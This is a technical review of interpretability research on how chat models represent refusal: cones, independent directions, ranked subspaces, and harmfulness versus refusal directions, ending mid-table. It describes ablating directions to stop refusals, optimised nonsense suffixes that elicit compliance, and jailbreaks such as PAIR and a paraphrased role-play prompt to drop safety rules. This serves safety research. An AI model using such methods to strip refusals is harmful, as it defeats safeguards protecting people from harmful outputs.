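Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether different directions in a cone have different effects. For each harmful prompt, they drew several directions from the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B and kept the result of the most effective one. Because several attempts are more likely to succeed than one, they gave a single direction found using gradients the same number of attempts, with random variation in the replies. The cone did better when there were few attempts, but with many, the random variation mattered more than the choice of direction. They take the cone's advantage with few attempts as a sign that its directions capture complementary aspects of refusal.

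### A cone from a single threshold

A model with only one rule for refusing can also have a refusal cone. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the model refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. A harmful prompt is at (1, 1), where the sum is 2, and a harmless one is at (0, 0).

Ablating a unit direction (a, b) subtracts (a + b)(a, b) from the harmful activation, so the sum of its coordinates falls by (a + b)². Since a² + b² = 1, this equals 1 + 2ab, and the remaining sum is

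2 − (1 + 2ab) = 1 − 2ab.

| Direction ablated | Remaining sum | Does the model still refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | No |
| (0, 1) | 1 | No |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.04 | No |
| (0.71, 0.71), the diagonal | 0 | No |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1.96 | Yes |

If neither a nor b is negative, ab isn't negative, so the remaining sum is at most 1 and the model stops refusing. If a and b have opposite signs, the remaining sum is above 1, and the model still refuses if ab is below −0.25.

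Directions in this quarter of the plane also pass the addition test. Adding α(a, b) to the harmless prompt raises its sum by α(a + b). Since a + b is at least 1 for every unit direction with no negative entries, a large enough α always produces a refusal. Ablation leaves the harmless prompt at (0, 0). The whole quarter-plane is therefore a two-dimensional refusal cone.

Yet the model's decision depends on a single number, the sum, and ablating the diagonal direction removes the entire signal. Ablating (1, 0) works only because removing half of the signal is enough to bring the sum below the threshold. A model can therefore have a refusal cone even when one direction is sufficient. Evidence against the one-direction view would have to show that no single direction can do what several directions do together.

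The same model could also produce the results that Wollschläger and colleagues got by sampling several directions. Suppose one harmful prompt sits at (2, 0) and another at (0, 2). Ablating (1, 0) stops the refusal at (2, 0) but not at (0, 2), and ablating (0, 1) does the opposite. Trying both directions on each prompt and keeping the better result would stop both refusals, although ablating the diagonal (1, 1) alone would too. Directions can therefore complement each other without acting on different mechanisms.

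### Why right angles don't guarantee independence

If two unit vectors r and v are at right angles, ablating v leaves an activation's component along r unchanged:

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x.

This holds only at the point of ablation. Later layers compute their contributions from the whole activation, so anything they would have derived from the component along v disappears too. For example, a layer that adds half of the first coordinate to the second turns (2, 1) into (2, 2). If the experimenter ablates the first coordinate beforehand, the layer receives (0, 1) and adds nothing, so the second coordinate ends up at 1 instead of 2, even though the two axes are at right angles.

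Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interference in real models. They used gradient descent to find a refusal direction at right angles to the mean vector in Gemma 2 2B. They then ablated each direction in turn and measured the cosine similarity between the other direction and the activations on 128 harmful prompts at each layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. For the same reason, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) relies on ablation and addition, rather than the angle of about 75° between them, to show that two refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B have different roles.

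Vectors at right angles can even have identical effects. If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, adding (1, 1) produces the same output as adding (1, −1), because both raise that coordinate by 1. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalises this argument. If some directions don't affect the output, adding any amount of them to a vector doesn't change its effect, so behaviour alone can't identify a unique vector. The proof treats the later layers as approximately linear.

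They also tested five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in two models. For each trait, they extracted one vector from averages and another from the direction of greatest variation. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. However, two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions may have the same effect because neither has much effect. Refusal wasn't one of the traits, but the argument shows why different refusal directions need not carry different signals.

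Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer l in a chosen set,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, r) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with v ablated, r) and cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, v) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with r ablated, v).

Ablating either direction must leave unchanged how strongly the activations express the other, as measured by cosine similarity. The ablation applies at layer l and all earlier layers, so the comparison includes the effects of earlier ablations on later computation. To find such directions, the optimisation penalises any change in these cosines on harmful prompts. The penalty excludes the final layers, where it would constrain the output too much, so the independence is approximate and applies to most of the network.

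The search found a refusal direction nearly independent of the mean vector in Gemma 2 2B. Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for more, requiring each to be independent of the mean vector and all earlier directions. They found several in different models. Ablating any one of them stopped refusals much more often than ablating random vectors did, but the effect shrank with each new direction. The researchers suggest that either each added condition makes the search harder or models have only a limited number of independent refusal directions.

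Each independent direction had a weaker effect than the mean vector, but the effects accumulated. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate on harmful prompts rose each time Wollschläger and colleagues ablated another direction. With four, it exceeded the rate for the mean vector, and further directions added little. Ablating several mean vectors from different layers brought no such gain, which makes it less likely that removing more vectors is enough by itself, although those mean vectors may largely overlap. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from disturbing the model more, since ablating four directions removes more of each activation than ablating one.

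### Do independent directions mean separate mechanisms?

In a summary for lay readers, Wollschläger and colleagues attribute refusal to "multiple, functionally distinct internal mechanisms", but representational independence doesn't establish this. It concerns how strongly activations express each direction, not what later layers do with them. Changing how strongly one direction is expressed can leave the other unaffected even when both contribute to the same decision, as x₁ and x₂ do in the threshold example.

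Cumulative effects don't establish it either. If the threshold in that example were 0.5 instead of 1.5, ablating one coordinate of the prompt at (1, 1) would leave a sum of 1, so the model would still refuse. Ablating both would stop the refusal. Each coordinate would seem to make its own contribution, even though the model has only one rule.

An intervention can also work through a part of the network that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a tiny network whose three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output normally comes entirely from the third. Copying the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from one run to another changes the output exactly as much as copying the third unit does, because it gives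 the second unit a nonzero value.

Ablation can mislead in the same way. Ablating (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output becomes 2(−x/2) + x = 0. Ablating the third unit also makes the output 0. These two directions are at right angles, and ablating either leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged. The cosines change because the activation becomes shorter, but the change is nearly zero in an activation with thousands of other entries. Two directions can therefore pass the ablation test and be practically independent in a network with only one working route from input to output.

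*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* proposes checks for this illusion. The experimenter splits the direction into a part that affects later computation and a part that doesn't, then repeats the intervention using only the first part. If the effect survives, the illusion is less likely. The experimenter can also compare how much ordinary activations vary along the two parts, since a dormant part barely varies.

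Such checks are useful for refusal directions at right angles to the mean vector. If μ and ν are the harmful and harmless averages and r·(μ − ν) = 0, then harmful and harmless prompts have the same average component along r at the layer and token where the mean vector comes from. Ablating r there can't reduce the average difference between the two groups, so it must stop refusals in some other way. It might remove something both groups share, which would act like a constant push away from refusal. Or it might act on differences between individual prompts, or at other layers and tokens. Only some of these possibilities would make r part of how the model normally decides to refuse.

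Training a direction to have a large effect makes the problem worse. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) tested trained directions by copying components of activations between runs. In one small Qwen model that judged a movie review, copying only the component along a trained direction changed the answer three times as much as copying the entire activation. This is possible because the rest of the activation counteracts the change. Training directions to match the effect of the whole activation, rather than to have the largest possible effect, removed most of the excess across 14 models.

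Their experiments used base models and didn't involve ablation or addition, so the numbers don't carry over to refusal. The concern still applies, because the search for refusal directions also optimises vectors for their effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to remove a behaviour may suppress it through a route the network doesn't normally use. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that a difference in means has no such excess when copied between runs. The mean vector may be cruder than a trained direction, but it is less likely to reflect the training goal rather than the model.

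Wollschläger and colleagues addressed part of this worry by testing whether text alone can suppress an independent direction. They appended nonsense strings to harmful requests and optimised the strings to weaken the first independent direction and elicit compliance. The strings weakened the direction considerably, and the model complied with 36% of the requests, about as often as when they ablated the direction. Text alone can therefore affect the direction, but the optimiser also rewarded compliance directly, so the strings may have worked partly through other directions. Results from optimised nonsense are also weak evidence about whether the model relies on the direction when it responds to ordinary harmful requests.

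Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised all their directions on the same example replies, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They propose using more varied replies or a judge model's score instead. They also can't rule out that other regions of activation space control refusal. Because they generated the shared replies with the mean vector, similar effects are unsurprising and don't show that each direction plays a role of its own.

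If separate mechanisms could each trigger refusal alone, removing one would leave the others to take over. Ordinary chat models don't appear to have backups of this kind. When Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, ablated the mean vector in four models, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply. They conclude that any redundancy among refusal features is "not functional". They then trained models in rounds to keep refusing after the removal of every refusal direction found so far. The trained models had several independent refusal directions. Prompts designed to defeat refusal couldn't suppress all of them at once, and succeeded 90 to 97% less often than before the training.

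Refusal could instead come from separate mechanisms that each handle different requests. Ablating one direction would then stop some refusals, and ablating more directions would stop more, as happened in Gemma 2 2B. A single decision that depends on several directions would produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to compare which requests each direction affects and check whether any one direction affects them all.

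## The case for a ranked subspace: one main direction and smaller ones

All directions in a refusal cone should control refusal, so none has a special status. Other researchers describe refusal as a ranked subspace, with one main direction that largely determines whether the model refuses and several smaller ones that respond to particular features of a request, such as role-play. They usually find these directions by decomposing a matrix, which takes less compute than a gradient search and ranks the directions automatically. But the ranking reflects how much activations vary along each direction, and activations can vary a lot along a direction that doesn't affect refusal.

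### Decomposing a matrix of differences

The difference in means reduces all the harmful prompts to one vector, which loses the variation between them. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, keeps that variation in a matrix with one row per harmful prompt. Each row is the activation on that prompt minus the average harmless activation, so the average of the rows is exactly the difference in means.

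Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that account for most of such a matrix. The first singular vector is the unit vector with the largest sum of squared dot products with the rows, and the square root of that sum is the first singular value, σ₁. The second singular vector has the largest such sum among unit vectors at right angles to the first, and so on. The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of the rows.

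Stable rank summarises how widely the matrix spreads its weight:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁².

It equals 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and it grows as other directions carry more of the weight.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same calculation, except that it first subtracts the average row from every row, a step called centring. Centring makes sense for studying how prompts differ from one another, but here it would subtract the refusal direction, which is the average row of this matrix.

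### Two rankings of the same data

Suppose four harmful prompts give the differences (4, 1, 0), (4, −1, 0), (4, 0, 2) and (4, 0, −2). Their mean is (4, 0, 0), and subtracting it to centre them gives (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2). With or without centring, the singular vectors are the three axes, so the sum of the squared entries in a column is the weight on that axis.

| Axis | Squared length without centring (SVD) | Squared length after centring (PCA) |
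|---|---|---|
| First | 64 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 74 | 10 |
| Stable rank | 74/64 ≈ 1.16 | 10/8 = 1.25 |

Uncentred SVD ranks the first axis highest, with 64 of the 74 units, while PCA discards that axis and puts the third axis at the top. Two researchers could therefore both report a "refusal subspace" for this model but disagree about its main direction. Ablating PCA's top component would leave the average shift unchanged at (4, 0, 0).

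Two methods that are both called PCA can rank directions differently. *EasySteer* (2025), a toolkit for steering models, offers two variants for pairs of positive and negative examples. "Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, which leaves half the difference and its negative. These average to zero, so centring doesn't remove the shift that the pairs share, and the top component is the same as in an uncentred SVD of the differences. "Diff PCA" uses the differences themselves, and centring them in the standard way removes the shared shift.

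A singular vector also has no natural sign, since v and −v fit the data equally well. EasySteer chooses the sign that gives the positive examples the higher average projection. This rule can't determine the sign of PCA's top component in the worked example, because harmful and harmless prompts have the same average along the third axis.

Stable rank also needs careful interpretation. If the shared shift in the example were ten times longer, the uncentred stable rank would fall to about 1.002, even though the variation along the other two axes would be unchanged. A value near 1 therefore shows that the shared shift is long compared with the variation around it, but does not show whether that variation matters. Labunets links low stable rank to repetitive refusals in the training data, and separates the shared shift from the variation by defining the refusal subspace as the mean vector plus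 the directions of the centred variation.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) also keeps the mean, taking it as the first direction and adding the three leading components of the centred differences. The aim was to protect refusal while removing a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker has trained a model to show whenever a hidden trigger appears. In a version of Qwen3 4B, most of the overlap between the backdoor direction and this four-dimensional subspace lay outside the mean direction. That alone is weak evidence that the smaller directions matter, because a random vector would also have, on average, three quarters of its squared overlap with the subspace in those three directions.

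### The mean as a single cluster

Clustering is another way to get several directions from the same matrix. The k-means method chooses k centres so that the squared distances from the rows to their nearest centres add up to as little as possible. With one cluster, the centre is the mean. For n differences dᵢ with mean d̄ and any vector v,

Σ‖dᵢ − v‖² = Σ‖dᵢ − d̄‖² + n‖d̄ − v‖².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero only when v equals d̄. In the example, the total is 10 for the mean and 74 for the zero vector.

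In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) prove the corresponding result for steering. Adding the mean of the differences to every negative example brings them closer to their positive counterparts, by average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. The theorem concerns distances between activations, so it doesn't guarantee that the mean has the largest effect on behaviour.

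With three clusters, the best centres in the example are (4, 0, 0), (4, 0, 2) and (4, 0, −2), and the squared error falls from 10 to 2. The cosines between these centres range from 0.6 to 0.89. Clustering gives several versions of the main direction, whereas SVD gives it once and then adds corrections at right angles to it. *SOM Directions are Better than One* uses self-organising maps, which arrange many such centres on a grid, to extend the mean vector to several closely related directions.

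### Does a direction that explains variance also control refusal?

SVD and PCA use only activations, not the model's replies. In the example, PCA ranks the third axis first, but a model that refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2 would not depend on that axis. If the model instead refused whenever the second coordinate exceeded 0.5, refusal would depend on an axis that carries only 2 of the 74 units. High variance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a component to control refusal, so each component needs its own causal test.

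Im and Li compared several kinds of vector by adding them to a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at the same layer. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, the model chose the intended answer 90% of the time with the mean difference, 80% with the weights of a trained classifier and 64% with the top principal component of the differences. The mean difference also did better than the principal component on the other six behaviours they tested. For one of these, willingness to accept correction, a plot of the activations showed that the component did worse because the positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly at right angles to it, much as in the worked example.

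*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found the opposite. PCA of differences was the strongest method in its main comparison. Removing the PCA component from one type of mean vector lowered steering success by 8 to 22 percentage points, so the component must have overlapped with those vectors. Such overlap can occur even after centring if prompts move in the same direction by different amounts. For instance, the differences (2, 0) and (6, 0) have both their mean and all their variance on the first axis. PCA's success in one study is therefore a poor guide to its performance on other data.

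How closely the individual differences agree better indicates whether one vector will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured this agreement as the average cosine between each difference and the resulting steering vector, and found that it predicted how well steering worked. In the four-vector example, this average is about 0.93.

Variance can also make a behaviour look more complex than it is. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, counted how many principal components it takes to cover 80% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's activations. Over-refusals needed more components than refusals of harmful prompts. But the over-refused prompts came from several tasks, including translation and sentiment analysis, and differences between tasks add variance whether or not they affect refusal. The study's causal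 test ablated only one mean direction, which cut refusals of harmful prompts from 68% to 20%.

When researchers have tested ranked components one at a time, the lower ones have often had little effect. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* reports that in Qwen3 8B, adding the top direction induced refusal, while adding the third or fourth barely changed the model's behaviour.

### What safety training changed in Llama 3 8B

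In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for a ranked subspace. They compared a model before and after safety training, rather than comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that had already learned to refuse. The extra training taught it to handle jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, for example by presenting a harmful request as fiction.

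The training set contained 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. Pan and colleagues trained one version of the model by supervised fine-tuning, which uses a target output for each prompt, and another by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a preferred and a rejected reply. They report that the average harmfulness of replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while refusal accuracy rose to 90%.

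To find what had changed, they recorded the activation x at the position of the first generated token, at each layer of the original model, and the corresponding activation in the trained model. They then fitted a matrix W and a constant vector b so that Wx + b predicted the new activation as closely as possible. The predicted change is

(W − I)x + b,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Finally, they applied SVD to W − I and kept its right singular vectors as the components.

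These components, the right singular vectors of W − I, show what the change depends on, while those of a matrix of stacked differences show the directions in which the activations move. Suppose training adds three times the second coordinate to the first, so that the change is (3x₂, 0). The activations move only along the first axis, but the right singular vector is (0, 1) because the second coordinate determines how far they move. The decomposition also leaves out b, which contains any shift that is the same for every prompt, so the method can lose a shared shift much as centring does.

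Pan and colleagues measured the subspace's size by its effective rank, the smallest number of components whose squared singular values reach a chosen share of the total. In the uncentred four-vector example, the effective rank is 1 for a share of 80% and 2 for 95%. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 1 throughout the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. After DPO, it kept rising until the last layer, which Pan and colleagues tentatively attributed to more varied outputs.

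They describe these shares as variance explained, but the singular values of W − I do not reflect how much the original activations vary along each input direction. A component with a large singular value contributes little to the change if the activations barely vary along its input direction.

Pan and colleagues say in the main text that they trained the supervised version to refuse harmful requests, but in the appendix they describe the targets as labels that mark each prompt as safe or unsafe. If the model learned to produce one of two labels, one would expect a single dimension at the last layer. The main component may then represent the classification of a prompt rather than the decision to refuse it.

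Pan and colleagues found that in later layers the first component, which they call dominant, predicted whether the model would refuse about as well as a conventional refusal direction did. In earlier layers it did worse. The best of the first 100 components in each layer came closer to the conventional direction's accuracy, although all of them had near-zero cosine similarity with that direction. Pan and colleagues conclude that the conventional direction combines several safety features.

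The best of 100 candidates may predict refusal well by chance, but a similar search among components of the trained model's own activations found none that predicted refusal, so the result is unlikely to be luck alone. It is still only evidence about predicting refusal, not about controlling it.

### What the smaller components respond to

A component is only a list of numbers, so Pan and colleagues had to work out what each component represents. They adapted relevance propagation, a method that traces a quantity inside a network back to its causes. The method starts with the squared length of the activation's projection onto a component and divides this score among the inputs that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. It repeats the division layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Tracing the score back to the words of the prompt shows what activates the component, and tracing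 it to components in earlier layers shows what feeds into it.

They illustrate the method with a prompt that combines several jailbreak techniques. It tells the model to act as an experimental ChatGPT free of safety rules, imagine a fictional study of how online communities promote divisive ideologies, and begin with a cheerful agreement to help. The table lists the words most relevant to four components in layer 14. The last column gives each component's relevance to the dominant component in layer 25. A negative score means that the layer 14 component works against the dominant one.

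| Component in layer 14 | Most relevant words or word pieces | Relevance to the dominant component in layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First | "divisive", "ideologies", "PT", "not" | 0.517 |
| Second | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| Fifth | "Chat", "G", "PT" | 0.094 |
| Sixth | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

The first component responds mainly to the harmful subject and contributes about five times as much as any of the others. The second responds to hypothetical framing and makes refusal less likely. The fifth responds to mentions of ChatGPT, which Pan and colleagues link to role-play jailbreaks, and makes refusal more likely. These labels are plausible but tentative because the words come from one prompt written for the purpose. The first component also responds to "PT", a piece of "ChatGPT", so the components don't fully separate harm from role-play.

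Traces between layers show that each component in the early layers depends on several components of the previous layer. From about layer 15, each depends mostly on its counterpart in the previous layer, so the dominant component in layer 20 comes largely from the one in layer 19. The accuracy of refusal predictions also levels off around layer 15, while their confidence continues to grow. This suggests that the model gathers several features of a prompt in its early and middle layers and combines them into one direction, which it then strengthens.

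### Removing the components

Pan and colleagues offer a theorem and experiments to show that their components affect behaviour, but their proof of the theorem is invalid. According to the theorem, every component learned in successful training must help with the training task. To prove this, they suppose that some component is useless, note that removing it would leave the training score unchanged, and conclude that training could not have converged. But a model without the useless component would only match the trained model's score, so the trained model could still be optimal. Training can leave behind changes that do nothing, so only the experiments can show which components matter.

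The experiments used the model version trained with supervised fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues removed components while the model generated replies, and measured side effects by its perplexity on ordinary instructions. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the expected answers better. It was 7.10 before safety training.

| What they removed | Effect on refusal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 6.59 |
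| Dominant component, layer 25 | The model lost its ability to refuse | 7.04 |
| Sixth component, layer 14 | The model no longer refused jailbreaks from PAIR but still handled the others | 7.32 |
| Most of the smaller components | The model refused less often | 7.23 |

The first removal fits the one-direction view as well as the ranked one, since removing a single late direction was enough to end refusal. The case for smaller directions depends mostly on the sixth component, which responds to imagined scenarios and instructions to start by agreeing. PAIR, an automated jailbreak method that repeatedly rewrites a request, often produces prompts with these features. If removing the component affects only this kind of jailbreak, it has a specific function.

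Another possible explanation is that the model's refusals of PAIR prompts were the most fragile, and so the first to fail under any disturbance. The model learned to refuse PAIR prompts more slowly than most other jailbreaks. After training on 80 examples of each method, 12% of PAIR prompts still got through, compared with 0 to 3% for three other methods. Removing the sixth component also raised perplexity more than removing the dominant one did (0.73 against 0.45). Removing a random direction with the same side effects would distinguish between these explanations, but Pan and colleagues don't describe such a control.

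In the third experiment, the researchers suppressed most of the smaller components but kept those closely correlated with harmfulness, so that the model could still refuse plainly harmful prompts. Refusals fell, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the smaller components support the dominant one. However, the activations for harmful prompts moved further from those for harmless ones along the dominant component. If that component simply measured the model's tendency to refuse, refusals should have become more frequent. The intervention may instead have pushed the activations outside the range that later layers can process properly.

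Testing with changed prompts avoids this problem because it doesn't edit the activations directly. Pan and colleagues had another model reword jailbreaks to avoid the words most relevant to refusal, which moved the activations towards those of harmless prompts. After safety training on 80 examples per method, 42% of the reworded prompts still bypassed refusal. The training had evidently taught the model to refuse partly based on wording rather than harm. But Pan and colleagues chose the words by their relevance to the dominant component, and rewording changes much else about a prompt, so the result provides little evidence about the smaller components.

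All the evidence about components comes from one model. Pan and colleagues applied the same DPO training to two others, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, but report only how well those models learned to refuse.

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* states in a lay summary that the model uses "several independent factors simultaneously". The paper's traces suggest that the factors are less independent than this, with smaller components affecting refusal by feeding into the dominant one. If so, restoring the dominant component to its usual value after removing the smaller ones should bring the refusals back. If the refusals did not return, the smaller components would have to affect the output by a route that bypasses the dominant one.

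## Recognising harm and refusing as two separate representations

Refusing a request because it is harmful involves judging the request and deciding how to reply. The decision may not follow the judgement, since chat models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Some researchers argue that models represent the judgement and the decision separately, and that the usual difference in means combines them. If so, some of the extra dimensions that other researchers attribute to refusal may represent harmfulness instead.

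### Why the usual prompts can't separate them

In the standard prompt collections, harm and refusal nearly always occur together. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures harmfulness and the second measures the decision to refuse. Refused harmful prompts might then average (4, 3), answered harmful ones (4, 0), refused harmless ones (0, 3) and answered harmless ones (0, 0).

| Contrast | Difference in means | What it captures |
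|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless (the usual one) | (4, 3) | Both |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | (0, 3) | Refusal |
| Refused harmful minus refused harmless | (4, 0) | Harmfulness |
| Answered harmful minus answered harmless | (4, 0) | Harmfulness |

If the model refuses whenever the second coordinate exceeds 1, the larger component of the usual vector, (4, 3), has no effect on refusal. The vector still passes both causal tests. Ablating it takes (4, 3) to (0, 0), which stops refusal, and adding it at full length takes (0, 0) to (4, 3), which causes it. Passing both tests therefore doesn't show that a vector represents refusal alone.

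The second contrast in the table uses only harmful prompts. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) build their refusal vector this way, subtracting the average activation on harmful prompts that the model answers from the average on those it refuses. They chose this contrast to reduce features that come from harmful content.

Comparing refused harmful prompts with answered ones can't completely remove differences in harmfulness, because which harmful prompts a model answers isn't random. Suppose the first coordinate measures harmfulness and the second measures refusal. If the refused prompts average (4, 3) and the answered ones are milder and average (2, 0), the difference is (2, 3), which still includes harmfulness. A cleaner design would compare refusals with answers to the same prompts.

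### Two tokens, two groupings

Zhao and colleagues looked for the separation at different tokens. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the chat template in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each layer and token, they computed the average activation for refused harmful prompts and for answered harmless ones. They then scored any other activation h by

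s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average).

A positive score means h is closer to the refused harmful prompts. The informative cases are harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused, because they separate harmfulness from refusal. One of the harmless prompts it refused was a question about how to "strangle options" to make more money.

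At the last request token, both kinds of prompt fell mainly on the side that matched their harmfulness. At the last template token, they fell on the side that matched the model's response. This grouping by response appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Among the neighbouring tokens Zhao and colleagues tried, only the last request token grouped both kinds by harmfulness in all three models.

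The evidence from answered harmful prompts is weaker than it looks. These prompts are rare under the normal template, and the appendix indicates that Zhao and colleagues found some by removing the template's closing tokens. But removing those tokens can't change the activation at the last request token, which comes before them. If the model would refuse such a prompt under the normal template, it is unsurprising that its activation lies near those of other refused harmful prompts.

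Zhao and colleagues also measured the separation. They averaged the score at the last request token over all layers and used the sign of the average to classify prompts the model had handled wrongly.

| Model | Refused harmless prompts classed as harmless | Answered harmful prompts classed as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

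In all three models, most of the wrongly refused prompts looked harmless at the request token, which supports the view that harm recognition and refusal are represented separately. The evidence from wrongly answered prompts is strong only in Llama 2. In the other two models, over 40% of these prompts looked harmless at the request token, so the models may have answered them because they did not represent them as harmful.

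### A question with the answers reversed

Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as the difference in means at the last request token, and the refusal direction as the difference at the last template token. Both come mainly from the usual contrast between refused harmful and answered harmless prompts, so they differ in the token at which the means are taken.

Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the highest refusal rate was 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

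Because both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which a model that recognises harm should say yes. The prompt describes the user's request, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A direction that makes a harmless request seem harmful should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while one that only makes the model decline should leave it at "No". The table shows the main pattern for Qwen2.

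| Request | Intervention | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | Stays "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Changes to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Stays "Certainly" |

Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", even though the requests were no more harmful than before. This is consistent with the direction controlling whether the model declines or agrees, whatever the question. Zhao and colleagues found similar results with other wordings and with Llama 3, although they had to adapt the question to each model because small models sometimes ignored it.

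The opposite results could depend partly on where Zhao and colleagues intervened. They added the harmfulness direction only at tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction at every token, including the template, because the refusal direction had almost no effect otherwise. In a further test, they took harmful-minus-harmless vectors from several tokens and added each one only before the question. The vector from the last request token had the strongest effect on the answers in both Qwen2 and Llama 3, which supports its link with harmfulness.

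A later replication, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), had mixed results. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5 14B and, at first, 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. A rerun on Llama fixed the length of the added vector and included a random direction as a control. This time the harmfulness direction reversed no judgements and pushed replies towards "safe". The causal evidence is thus more consistent for Qwen models than for Llama.

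### The angle between the two directions

Zhao and colleagues report an average cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cosine depends heavily on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in layer 27. A researcher who measured only layer 12 would conclude that the model has a single direction for both harmfulness and refusal.

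The angle also depends on the token at which each direction is measured. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the last request token and the refusal direction at a later token. When he took both directions from the last request token, the cosine was 0.977, but he notes that the prompt sets for the two directions overlap so much there that the agreement is close to tautological. Within the model's written reasoning, the cosine was 0.49 after he rescaled each dimension to equal variance.

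A low cosine between directions from different tokens could mean that the model represents two concepts, or that it represents one concept differently at each token. Chua and colleagues help to distinguish these possibilities by taking a second harmfulness direction and a second refusal direction from the first 32 tokens of replies. The second harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful replies minus the average for harmless ones. For the second refusal direction, they compare refusals with harmful replies obtained by ablating the original refusal direction.

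In layer 27, each new direction stayed aligned with the earlier direction for the same concept and was nearly perpendicular to the one for the other concept. We would expect this pattern if the model represented the two concepts separately, and Chua and colleagues report it in five model families. However, they selected the layer where the pattern was clearest, and in layer 12 all four directions lay close to a single axis.

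The jailbreak results raise doubts about the labels. Successful jailbreaks that gave the model a persona without rules activated the harmfulness direction and suppressed the refusal direction, as expected. Successful jailbreaks from PAIR, the automated rewriting method, suppressed the harmfulness direction and activated the refusal direction, yet the model answered. The refusal direction was also active while the model wrote harmful replies to both kinds of jailbreak, so in layer 27 it doesn't simply represent the decision to refuse.

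If jailbreaks exploit a gap between the representations of harm and refusal, closing that gap should make them less effective. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate both directions on harmful inputs, and jailbreak success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5 7B. But the training also used written refusals as targets, which could reduce jailbreak success even if the gap didn't change.

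### What the decision to refuse depends on

Reblitz-Richardson asked which information about a request influences refusal. He used pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help handling them honestly. He copied part of the activation from one request's run into the other's, then measured how far the result moved along the refusal direction. He divided this by the movement from copying the whole activation to get the copied part's share of the full effect.

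He compared two such parts, a single harmfulness direction and a subspace of up to 16 directions that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. To check that the subspace affected the model at all, he also measured its effect on moral judgement, meaning whether the model approves or disapproves of an action. The table gives the shares.

| Model | Effect on refusal, harmfulness direction | Effect on refusal, moral subspace | Effect on judgement, moral subspace |
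|---|---|---|---|
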